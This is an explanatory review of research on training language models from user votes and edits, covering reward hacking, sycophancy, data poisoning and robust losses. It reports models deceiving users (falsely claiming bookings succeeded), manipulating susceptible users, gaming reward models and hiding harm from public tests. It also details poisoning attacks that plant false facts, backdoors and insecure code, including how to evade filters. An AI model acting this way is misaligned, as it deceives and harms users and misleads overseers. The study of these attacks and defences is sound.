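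Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels altogether. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method shows the complaint to the same model and recalculates the probability of each word in the original reply. The learning signal for a word is

log (probability with the complaint / probability without it).

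If the probability of an unnecessary word falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the signal is log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely. An unrelated follow-up barely changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on training. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. The method doesn't separately check whether a complaint is true, so a false correction that changes the model's answer would also change its training.

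A system can also store corrections and look them up when a similar question arrives. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that storing both correct and incorrect feedback on the same question reduced accuracy, though by less than the most severe corruption it tested.

The most elaborate filter is UNO, which Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) present in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*. It works as follows:

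1. A language model discards empty or meaningless feedback and turns the rest into rules, such as "use non-technical language".
2. The system groups similar questions and rules.
3. For each question, the model predicts the rules without seeing the feedback. The distance between its rules and the users' is the "cognitive gap".
4. If a group's average gap is small, the system trains an add-on to the model on that feedback. A language model then compares answers with and without the add-on, and the system keeps it only if it wins often enough.
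5. If the gap is large or the add-on fails, the system instead trains a critic that suggests revisions to the model's draft answers.

On a test that asked for long answers to short prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.4 before training. Direct Preference Optimization on all the extracted feedback lowered the score to 70.4, while UNO raised it to 77.1. The users in this test were simulated, but UNO also did better than the alternatives on logs from real people.

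The comparison in step 4 depends on the judge's accuracy, and Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that language models often fail to recognize when feedback has improved an answer. A large gap is also ambiguous, since the users may have information the model lacks or may be wrong. UNO treats a small gap as safe on the assumption that noisy feedback is random and so rarely resembles the model's predictions. An attacker could get around this by writing feedback that resembles those predictions.

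## Chat models tuned on hearts and thumbs-up

Most of the defences described so far look for votes that are careless, mistaken or malicious. But honest votes can also make a chat model worse, as Meta and OpenAI have found with their own products.

### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues wanted to train the Meta AI chatbot on a user reaction that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. They compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down by checking which new users were still active in their second week. When the share of replies that a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of the user staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The researchers chose hearts as the training signal. These figures are only correlations. People who already like a chatbot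 may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

The researchers then trained a reward model on a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart. Because hearts were rare, they raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%.

Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the hearted reply higher 85% of the time. It also predicted how users would react to new versions of the chatbot. Across ten versions, the average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests. Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to win hearts, so the test didn't show whether the predictions would hold for a model trained to raise its score.

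Users gave many hearts at the end of a conversation, and the highest-scoring replies were often farewells or emotional or empathetic messages. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It also gave lower scores to refusals, even when the chatbot should have refused. Filtering such examples out of the training data with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so the researchers left most of them in and relied on a separate safety reward.

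They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own set of prompts. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring reply more likely.

The researchers compared three weights for hearts, keeping the weight for helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight for safety at 0.3. They tested each resulting model on at least a million prompts from real users.

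| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. About 1,000 replies per million received a heart before the change, so a 28% increase raises that to about 1,280. The smaller gain is about 97 extra hearts per million, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 187.

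The side effects grew with the weight. At 0.3, the helpfulness score was 16% lower, and the model had learned that saying goodbye earned hearts, since training messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. It began to end conversations for no reason, and answered one user's gibberish by saying goodbye again and again. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model raises its score by exploiting a feature that happens to go with approval. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

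Han and colleagues preferred the 0.1 weight, which reduced helpfulness less and did not produce the repeated goodbyes. They suggest it might be better to count the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high. A farewell would then earn the reward only where it was a sensible reply, but this would not correct the helpfulness model's mistakes.

### Four faults in thumbs-up models

Another Meta team decided against using such predictions as a direct training target. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict reactions including hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation largely agreed with a reward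 model trained on annotators' comparisons. But the team found four faults that made the predictions unsafe to optimize directly.

The first fault is that votes come late. If a user asks for help planning a trip, a good assistant may first ask about dates and budget. Users often don't vote on that question and give the thumbs-up to the final plan instead. The reward model therefore learns to score long answers above clarifying questions, even when the question made the answer possible.

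Users also tend to vote at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The reward model therefore learns to associate pleasantries with approval, much as Han and colleagues' model did with "bye". Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The ratio of up-votes to down-votes also differs between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose that both tasks get the same number of votes, but 90% of votes on images are positive and only 60% of votes on role-play are. A reward model that scored every image above every role-play reply, and broke ties at random, would rank an up-voted reply above a down-voted one 70% of the time, but its scores would be no help in choosing between two role-play replies. The 85% that Han and colleagues report may partly reflect this kind of shortcut, since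 hearts also clustered in certain kinds of conversation.

The last fault is that a user's earlier mood can affect a later vote. A user who has been happy for ten turns may approve of a mediocre eleventh reply. Nie and colleagues found that their reward models relied too much on signs of satisfaction earlier in the conversation and too little on the quality of the latest reply.

The team instead used annotators' comparisons as the main reward and gave user votes a smaller role. For each prompt, a model wrote several replies, and the team ranked them using the annotator-based reward model and predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and continue the conversation. If the best reply scored above a threshold, it became a training example. The votes could therefore influence which replies the model learned to imitate, but the team did not spend thousands of training steps optimizing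 the model to get more votes.

In Meta's offline tests on real users' conversations, a reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. On internal conversations the rate was only 43.7%. When Meta released the version, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Because this reward model was trained on annotators' comparisons, the episode shows that replacing users with annotators does not prevent reward hacking.

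Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement. But engagement was also the goal, and annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, so the results don't show that the method would make a model more truthful or better at disagreeing with its users.

Some bad habits came from sources other than the reward. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so cleaning up the votes would not have fixed the problem.

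### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

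In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, on May 2, it wrote that the update had included a reward based on users' votes, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

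Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the vote-based reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If training uses a weighted average of the two rewards, the flattering reply scores higher when the vote-based reward has more than a sixth of the total weight. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its rewards.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because some relied on the same kind of feedback. Before the launch, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, their choices between pairs of replies, and how they used the product. The users seemed to like it. If votes reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in such a test too. Most of the offline tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.

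Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavior or personality problems block a launch even when the numbers looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some models early, and offer users a choice of personalities. OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop training on votes.

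Researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in language models comes from this kind of training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which training on a reward increases sycophancy if agreeable replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its replies, and flattering replies always score higher than others. The highest-scoring of four replies will then be flattering 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time. If the model learns to flatter at that rate, repeating the process raises the share to 97%.

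Votes can reward flattery only if the model already produces some. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each major stage of training in three families of open models. Before preference tuning, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards, so preference tuning added little in those models. This suggests that removing votes from training would not remove sycophancy altogether. OpenAI's explanation could still be right, because the previous version of GPT-4o had been more balanced and something in the update must have made the difference.

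Training a reward model to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies may not solve the problem either. *Who's in Charge?* tested one such model on artificial prompts and found that it still sometimes preferred replies that were more likely to distort the user's beliefs or take decisions out of their hands.

### Manipulating the few who reward it

A model can also learn to treat users differently according to how they vote. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. Most experiments started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated each conversation. The researchers labeled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down,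 trained the chat model on them with KTO, and repeated the process.

In one setting, the model tried to book a flight, hotel or event, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the error and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist for support with problems such as gambling or drug use, and some approved of replies that encouraged the habit. When all the users voted this way, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage the habit.

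Since most real people would probably not reward such advice, the researchers then made only some of the users susceptible. Even when only 2% were, the model learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving the rest appropriate advice. It could do this because its input included a short profile of each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

The cue can be less obvious. In a follow-up experiment, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color: susceptible users preferred red and the others preferred blue. The model learned to target the red group even faster than it had learned to target gullible users. When the researchers removed all the initial differences, the model had to infer from the conversation who was susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

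When few users are susceptible to a harmful reply, a model needs a strong cue to identify them. Suppose the reply raises a susceptible user's rating by three points and lowers anyone else's by three. It raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, the cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. A detailed profile or a long memory of past conversations makes such a cue easier to find.

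Williams and colleagues tried two defenses. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was.

The second defence was a credibility check. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed those in which the chatbot's behavior seemed harmful, whatever the user's vote. The researchers tried several versions, including one with written principles, one that scored harm from 1 to 5, and one that used the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking experiment, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot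 instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to flag as harmful.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. Filtering individual votes may therefore not be enough if the remaining votes are all slightly biased in the same direction.

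Targeting also makes the damage hard to detect. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on the public tests. OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests could also miss such behavior unless they included the kinds of users the model had learned to target. Filtering votes by user would be difficult too, because these users sincerely like the replies they approve of and may vote sensibly on everything else.

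The simulations exaggerate some of the incentives, since real booking tools don't fail every time, and no real users took part. The models were also small by current standards, although the researchers found similar behavior in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it happens in commercial products.

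### Steering honest votes by choosing the voters

Voters' preferences are one source of bias, but the organization collecting the votes can also introduce bias by choosing who judges what. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies this in a setting where each person has time to judge only a few items.

Suppose Alice flags 80% of health replies as unsafe but only 30% of political ones, while Bob does the reverse. If Alice judges a political reply and Bob a health reply, they will produce 0.6 flags on average. If they swap, they will produce 1.6. In both cases, each person casts one honest vote and each reply gets one vote. A model trained on the second set of votes will tend to label more replies unsafe.

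The organizer has to know how each person's judgments vary with the subject. It would not help if Alice were stricter than Bob about everything, because she judges the same number of items under either plan, so her strictness adds the same number of flags.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on existing collections of judgments. They used each person's past judgments to predict how that person would judge each new item, and chose the assignments with the highest or lowest predicted total. In one test, 104 people each judged the safety of three chatbot replies, and each reply received three judgments. A language model trained on judgments from neutral assignments flagged 15.6% of new replies as unsafe, while one trained on judgments from steered assignments flagged 72.4%. When the same data was divided differently, the share rose only from 0% to 5%, and in the largest safety experiment the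 effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The results were steadier in a second collection, in which 48 people rated how hazardous road videos looked. Steering upward raised the trained model's scores by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and steering downward lowered them by 3.5, a gap of about 7 points between the two models. Increasing the number of ratings per video from three to six reduced the gap only to about 6.3 points.

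Checking how many votes each person or demographic group contributed would not reveal the steering, because Liu and colleagues kept these numbers fixed. They tested several ways of limiting it:

- When a public rule that ignored past judgments fixed half of the assignments, the gap on the road videos fell from 7.0 to 2.8 points, with the same number of ratings.
- When the organizer could link only 16 past ratings to each person instead of 288, the gap was 2.3 points. Keeping fewer personal records therefore also limits steering.
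- Requiring each person to judge a set number of items of each type reduced the gap for road videos, but did not clearly reduce it for chatbot replies.

These were simulations with recorded judgments, and Liu and colleagues do not report that any company has steered its feedback this way. Users of a chat product also usually decide for themselves when to vote. But a company makes the same kind of decision as in the simulations when it chooses which users to ask for a rating, or which conversations to send to which annotators. Random assignment, which Steinhardt and colleagues' method for hostile raters also requires, would remove the opportunity to steer. The company could then no longer send medical replies to doctors, though, or otherwise match questions to the people best able to judge them.

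## Planting false claims in a language model by voting

A user who can only prompt a chatbot and rate its replies can still try to teach it something false. Hillel and colleagues simulated such an attack on small models in *LLM Hypnosis* (revised 2026). The attacker asks for a reply that could be true or false, and approves it when it is false.

Many developers expected honest users to outvote a dishonest one, and thought that preference tuning changed a model's tone and style but not what it states as fact. The experiments cast doubt on both assumptions, although the attack worked much better in some tests than in others.

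### Getting a false reply to approve

The attacker needs a prompt that resembles the question other people will later ask. The prompt must also produce the false reply fairly often, but not every time. To do this, Hillel and colleagues gave the model a true and a false statement and told it to pick one at random. In some experiments, they also included the question itself. The simulated attacker then up-voted the false reply and down-voted the true one.

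Ideally, the false reply would come up half the time. It came up in 43% of attempts with GPT-5, 47% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 68% with Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model from 2023. Several wordings of the request worked about equally well, so blocking one would not stop the attack. The researchers used GPT-5 only to check that a stronger model would follow the instructions, and did not train it on the votes.

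### Why an uncertain reply teaches the most

Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from single votes. Like Direct Preference Optimization, it compares the model in training with a frozen copy. For each reply it calculates

*r* = log (probability under the current model / probability under the frozen copy).

A positive *r* means that training has made the reply more likely. In the usual setting, which gives both kinds of vote equal weight, the loss for one vote is

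- 1 − σ(*β*(*r* − *z*<sub>0</sub>)) for an up-vote
- 1 − σ(*β*(*z*<sub>0</sub> − *r*)) for a down-vote.

The function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference point *z*<sub>0</sub> measures how far the model has drifted from the copy overall, and *β*, which was 0.1 in these experiments, sets how quickly the loss levels off. Training reduces the loss by pushing *r* above *z*<sub>0</sub> for approved replies and below it for rejected ones.

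The push from one vote is the product of two factors. The first is *β* × σ × (1 − σ), where σ stands for σ(*β*(*r* − *z*<sub>0</sub>)). It is largest when *r* equals *z*<sub>0</sub> and shrinks towards zero as they move apart. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a possible protection against wrong votes. If an approved reply has become very unlikely under the current model, someone may have mislabelled it, and it has little effect on KTO training. However, correct but difficult examples can have little effect for the same reason.

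This protection does little against a new false claim. At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so *r* and *z*<sub>0</sub> are zero and every vote gets the full weight. Hillel and colleagues write that their attack works by choosing prompts where *r* is near zero, but at the start of training *r* is zero for all prompts.

The second factor, which measures how much the reply's probability can still change, explains the advantage of an uncertain reply. Suppose the model can give only two replies, and gives the false one with probability *p*. An up-vote for the false reply then pushes the model towards it in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the model already gives that reply 99% of the time, an up-vote has almost no effect. At 1%, each up-vote has a strong effect, but the attacker needs about a hundred attempts to get the false reply once. The average effect of an attempt is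 therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*).

| Chance of the false reply | Push from one up-vote | Average push per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The attacker gains most from a prompt that makes the two replies equally likely. If the attacker also down-votes the true reply whenever it appears, every figure in the last column doubles, so a 50% chance of each reply is still best.

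Honest users could counteract the attack by voting on the same question. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when voters disagree about two possible replies, a KTO step favors the majority's choice, provided that both kinds of vote have equal weight. But if the attacker made up the animal in question, nobody else is likely to ask about it, so the attacker's votes will be in the majority.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the rarer kind of vote. With ten down-votes for every up-vote, for instance, they would give each up-vote 10 to 15 times the weight of a down-vote. This helps a model learn from scarce up-votes, but it also increases the influence of anyone who up-votes a false reply.

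### What 200 poisoned examples changed

In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The honest examples came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated chatbot replies. Training took less than an hour on one high-end processor.

The researchers tried to plant three kinds of content: descriptions of two invented jungle animals, the "wag" and the "drizzle"; four false financial news stories, such as one about an emergency interest-rate rise by the US Federal Reserve; and computer code that connects to a website without checking its security certificate.

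In the first experiment, the attacker had direct access to the training data and paired plain questions about the invented animals with false answers marked as approved. The trained model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave false information in 93% of its answers to open-ended ones. Preference tuning can therefore change what a model presents as fact.

An attacker who could only write prompts and vote had less success, but still changed the model considerably. In the multiple-choice test, the model had to pick the correct one of two statements. Before training, it chose the invented fact 5% of the time. After training, it did so between 51% and 65% of the time, and the rate was highest when the attacker's prompts had included the question. For the false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%.

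When 100 poisoned votes were mixed with 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. An attacker could easily produce this mixture on a real service because so few honest users vote. At the 0.6% voting rate of the Google developers in the coding assistant study, collecting 10,000 honest votes would take about 1.7 million conversation turns. An attacker who got the false reply 43% of the time would need only about 230 attempts to cast 100 up-votes.

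The attack on code worked even when the trained model gave open-ended answers, 60% of which omitted the security check. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so an operator who looked only at such scores would miss the problem.

### Where the attack was weak

The model rarely repeated the invented facts when it had to answer in its own words. A workshop poster by Hillel and colleagues gives rates of 11% for the invented animals and 8% for the false news, both with large amounts of training data. In the revised paper, the rate for invented facts reached 16%, but only when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned. Even then, most users who asked about the animal would not get the false description.

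The format of the test probably explains much of the difference. The attacker prompts the model with a true and a false statement and rewards it for choosing the false one. A multiple-choice question is almost the same task, but an open-ended question is harder because the model has to produce the claim without seeing it. Insecure code may be easier to plant because it requires only one short setting in a program the model would have written anyway, though the researchers tested only one such flaw.

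In the multiple-choice tests, random guessing between two statements would select the false one half the time, so a rise from 5% to 51% may mean only that the model no longer distinguishes between them. The 81% for false news is stronger evidence that the model had come to favor the false statement, although it had already chosen the false news a third of the time before training.

Hillel and colleagues measured a far smaller effect with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of replies, than their revised abstract suggests. Their evidence is mostly about KTO, although they write in the abstract that the effects "persist under both KTO and DPO optimization". A company that trains on comparisons may therefore be less exposed.

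The researchers tested the attack on small models, not on a commercial service. They trained the models on datasets they had built to imitate the votes of an attacker and of honest users. A company might filter the votes, combine them with other rewards, or use them to train a reward model first, and the experiments don't show how effective the attack would be after these steps. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already have filters that reduce the risk, and say that they contacted major providers to help them address it.

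### The number of poisoned examples and their share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's effect depends much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. If the share mattered more, a large service would be fairly safe, because an attacker would need more votes as the number of honest ones grew. When the number matters more, growth offers little protection.

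The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the text to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In this case, the model was supposed to respond with gibberish when it saw a particular phrase. One hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough for models of every size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

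Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later, shorter stage of training that includes preference tuning. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

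A likely reason is that ordinary examples never contain the trigger, so they don't contradict the poisoned ones. Similarly, honest users are unlikely to ask about an invented animal, so few votes would contradict false claims about it. But honest users do ask about interest rates, and their votes could counteract false claims about the Federal Reserve. The finding is therefore more worrying for obscure subjects than for popular ones, though it comes from training on documents and example answers, not on votes.

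Later work has complicated the rule. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer in German only when the user was called Michael. When trained without clean data, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model needed about 50,000 poisoned examples to learn this and keep its answers to other users unchanged. Yet in one run with 97,500 clean examples, 2,500 poisoned ones were enough to produce German answers 92% of the time. The clean examples may have shown the model that the behavior applied only to Michael. Hillel and colleagues similarly report on their poster that honest preference data helped the planted behavior generalize.

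But enough clean data can still weaken a small attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with 100,000 clean examples learned the German habit from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Models learn from examples in small batches, and with 500 poisoned examples, the effect declined once batches averaged fewer than one of them. With 1,500, the effect persisted even among 400,000 clean examples. So an attack seems to need a minimum number of poisoned examples, which depends partly on how much clean data they are mixed with.

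The threshold may also differ between models and stages of training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depended on its size and how far it had been trained. An operator therefore can't assume that the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, or the 100 votes in *LLM Hypnosis*, are a general threshold.

### Attacks on code assistants through feedback

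Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot collect more detailed feedback than votes, including whether a programmer accepts a suggestion and how they then edit it. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) studied how a malicious user could exploit this feedback in *FDI*. Their attacker was stronger than the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, because an edit lets the user write part of the training example.

Sun and colleagues built two systems modeled on existing designs and did not attack any public service. The first was a version of Jigsaw, which helps people write code for data analysis. It stores users' corrections, and when a new question arrives, it gives the four most similar ones to the language model, in this case GPT-3.5. The attacker "corrected" code by adding a short malicious comment. The system stored 88 of the attacker's 94 corrections.

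Between 0.6% and 8.8% of other users' questions then led to a malicious suggestion, depending on the comment and the search method. Some comments contained instructions, such as to produce code that deleted files. These worked best when only one of the four retrieved examples was malicious, succeeding in 5–16% of cases. Other comments contained a web link or an advertisement for the model to copy. These almost never worked with one malicious example, but succeeded about 95% of the time or more when all four were malicious. Such an attacker doesn't have to wait for the model to be retrained, because a stored correction can affect the next similar question.

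The second system was a code-completion model with 350 million parameters, which the researchers trained on five successive batches of simulated feedback. They planted three backdoors, each with a trigger that might occur in ordinary code. One made the model suggest an outdated, insecure encryption protocol, another made it display an advertisement, and the third made it install a library whose name resembled a popular library's.

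The backdoors worked 69%, 21% and 29% of the time with nine poisoned examples among about 85,000 in the last batch. Sun and colleagues also poisoned the first batch and then trained on four clean ones to see how long the backdoors would last. The table shows the success rates before and after the clean training.

| Poison share of the first batch | Insecure protocol | Advertisement | Look-alike library |
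|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 79% → 0% | 22% → 0% | 32% → 0% |
| 0.1% | 99% → 3% | 91% → 0.3% | 99% → 0.1% |
| 1% | 99.9% → 96% | 100% → 31% | 99.7% → 92% |

Small attacks faded, but the attacker could restore them by poisoning a later batch. Souly and colleagues likewise found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can weaken an attack if the defender has enough trustworthy data. Operators may not be able to trust new user feedback for this purpose.

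Sun and colleagues estimate that about ten malicious accounts could manipulate a system with 100,000 users who share their data, if each account supplies the same amount of feedback. This assumes that an attacker needs to supply 0.01% of the feedback. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than the fraction, a single account could be enough, since nine poisoned examples had an effect. Their experiments can't show which matters more because the total amount of data was fixed, so the number and fraction changed together.

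### Why ordinary filters missed the attacks

Both systems had rules to keep out bad feedback, including a requirement that the code have correct syntax. Jigsaw also rejected corrections that changed too many characters. Sun and colleagues showed that an attacker could discover such rules by submitting different kinds of harmless edits and checking which later appeared in the system's suggestions. They found this way that Jigsaw accepted changes of 25 characters but not 50, so they shortened their malicious comments to fit.

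They then tested three defences from earlier research on poisoned data. Activation clustering splits the examples into two groups by the model's internal representations of them and treats one group as poisoned. Spectral signatures removes examples whose representations are unusual. ONION removes individual words that seem out of place. They used a poison share of 1%, which should have been the easiest to detect of the three shares they had tried.

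| Defence | Malicious material removed | Harmless material removed |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 4–44% | 5–45% |
| Spectral signatures | 2–3% | 2% |
| ONION | 18–55% | 46% |

The ranges cover four attacks. In each, activation clustering removed harmless examples at a slightly higher rate than malicious ones, so discarding examples at random would have worked at least as well. Spectral signatures was barely better than chance. ONION did somewhat better than chance against two attacks and much worse against the other two. When there was no attack, activation clustering still discarded 35% of the feedback and ONION 46%. The operator would therefore lose a lot of useful feedback for very little protection.

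Such filters look for data that stands out, and the attackers designed theirs to blend in. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* might be easier to spot in one respect, because the user's prompt often contains the false reply word for word. An operator could refuse to learn from replies that mostly repeat the user's text. This rule would also exclude many honest votes on tasks such as proofreading, and it could miss the attack on code, where the prompt names only the insecure setting and the model writes the rest of the program.

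Losses that correct for a known flip rate are poorly suited to cases where nearly every vote on one subject is false and most other votes are honest. A check against stored facts could expose the false claim of an interest-rate rise, but might have no entry for an invented animal.

Sun and colleagues suggest looking at the users as well as the data. An operator could collect feedback from verified or otherwise trustworthy accounts, train a model on it, and use that model to flag other users' feedback when it looks different. They did not test this, but they expect it would at least make an attack harder. An attacker could still get around it by buying or borrowing established accounts.

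## Training losses that allow for flipped votes

A developer can keep every vote and change the training loss so that the errors cancel out on average, instead of searching for false votes. This suits careless mistakes, which are hard to pick out one by one.

### The DPO loss

Most of this work concerns Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It uses the same log ratio *r* as KTO, and its loss for one pair of replies is

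−log σ(*β*(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>)).

The value of σ is the model's estimate of the probability *p* that the chosen reply is better, and the loss is −log *p*. At the start of training, both values of *r* are zero, so *p* is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training then raises *p*.

The size of the update from one pair is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference, so the preferences it finds least likely have the most effect. This helps the model learn from its mistakes, but it also gives flipped preferences the most influence once the model has learned enough to disagree with them. In KTO, the update shrinks when the model strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with the vote.

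### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every preference has the same known probability *e* of being the wrong way round, and that *e* is less than one half. Their method, robust DPO, corrects the loss as follows:

1. Calculate the ordinary DPO loss for the preference as recorded, and multiply it by 1 − *e*.
2. Calculate the loss with the two replies swapped, multiply it by *e*, and subtract the result.
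3. Divide by 1 − 2*e*.

To see why this works, let *C* be the loss for the correct label and *W* the loss for the wrong one. With probability 1 − *e* the recorded label is correct, and the corrected loss is ((1 − *e*)*C* − *eW*) / (1 − 2*e*). With probability *e* the label is wrong, and *C* and *W* change places. The average is

[(1 − *e*)²*C* − *e*(1 − *e*)*W* + *e*(1 − *e*)*W* − *e*²*C*] / (1 − 2*e*).

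The two terms with *W* cancel. Since (1 − *e*)² − *e*² equals 1 − 2*e*, the whole expression equals *C*, the loss that clean data would have given.

If *e* is 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the recorded loss minus 0.125 times the swapped loss. The table shows the result for a model that gives the better reply a probability of 0.8.

| Recorded label | Probability | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
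|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Flipped | 0.1 | 1.609 | 1.783 |
| Average | | 0.362 | 0.223 |

On average, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss for a correct label. But the correction does not identify the flipped pairs, and it makes them push the model harder in the wrong direction. It adds *e* / (1 − 2*e*), here 0.125, to the push from every pair. The method works because correct labels get the same addition and outnumber the flipped ones by nine to one.

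Some developers had already tried a simpler remedy, label smoothing, which adds *e* times the swapped loss instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident but doesn't remove the error caused by flipped labels. Suppose everyone prefers the same reply and a tenth of the labels are flipped. Ordinary DPO settles at *p* = 0.9 and the smoothed version at 0.82, while the corrected loss keeps pushing *p* towards 1, as clean data would.

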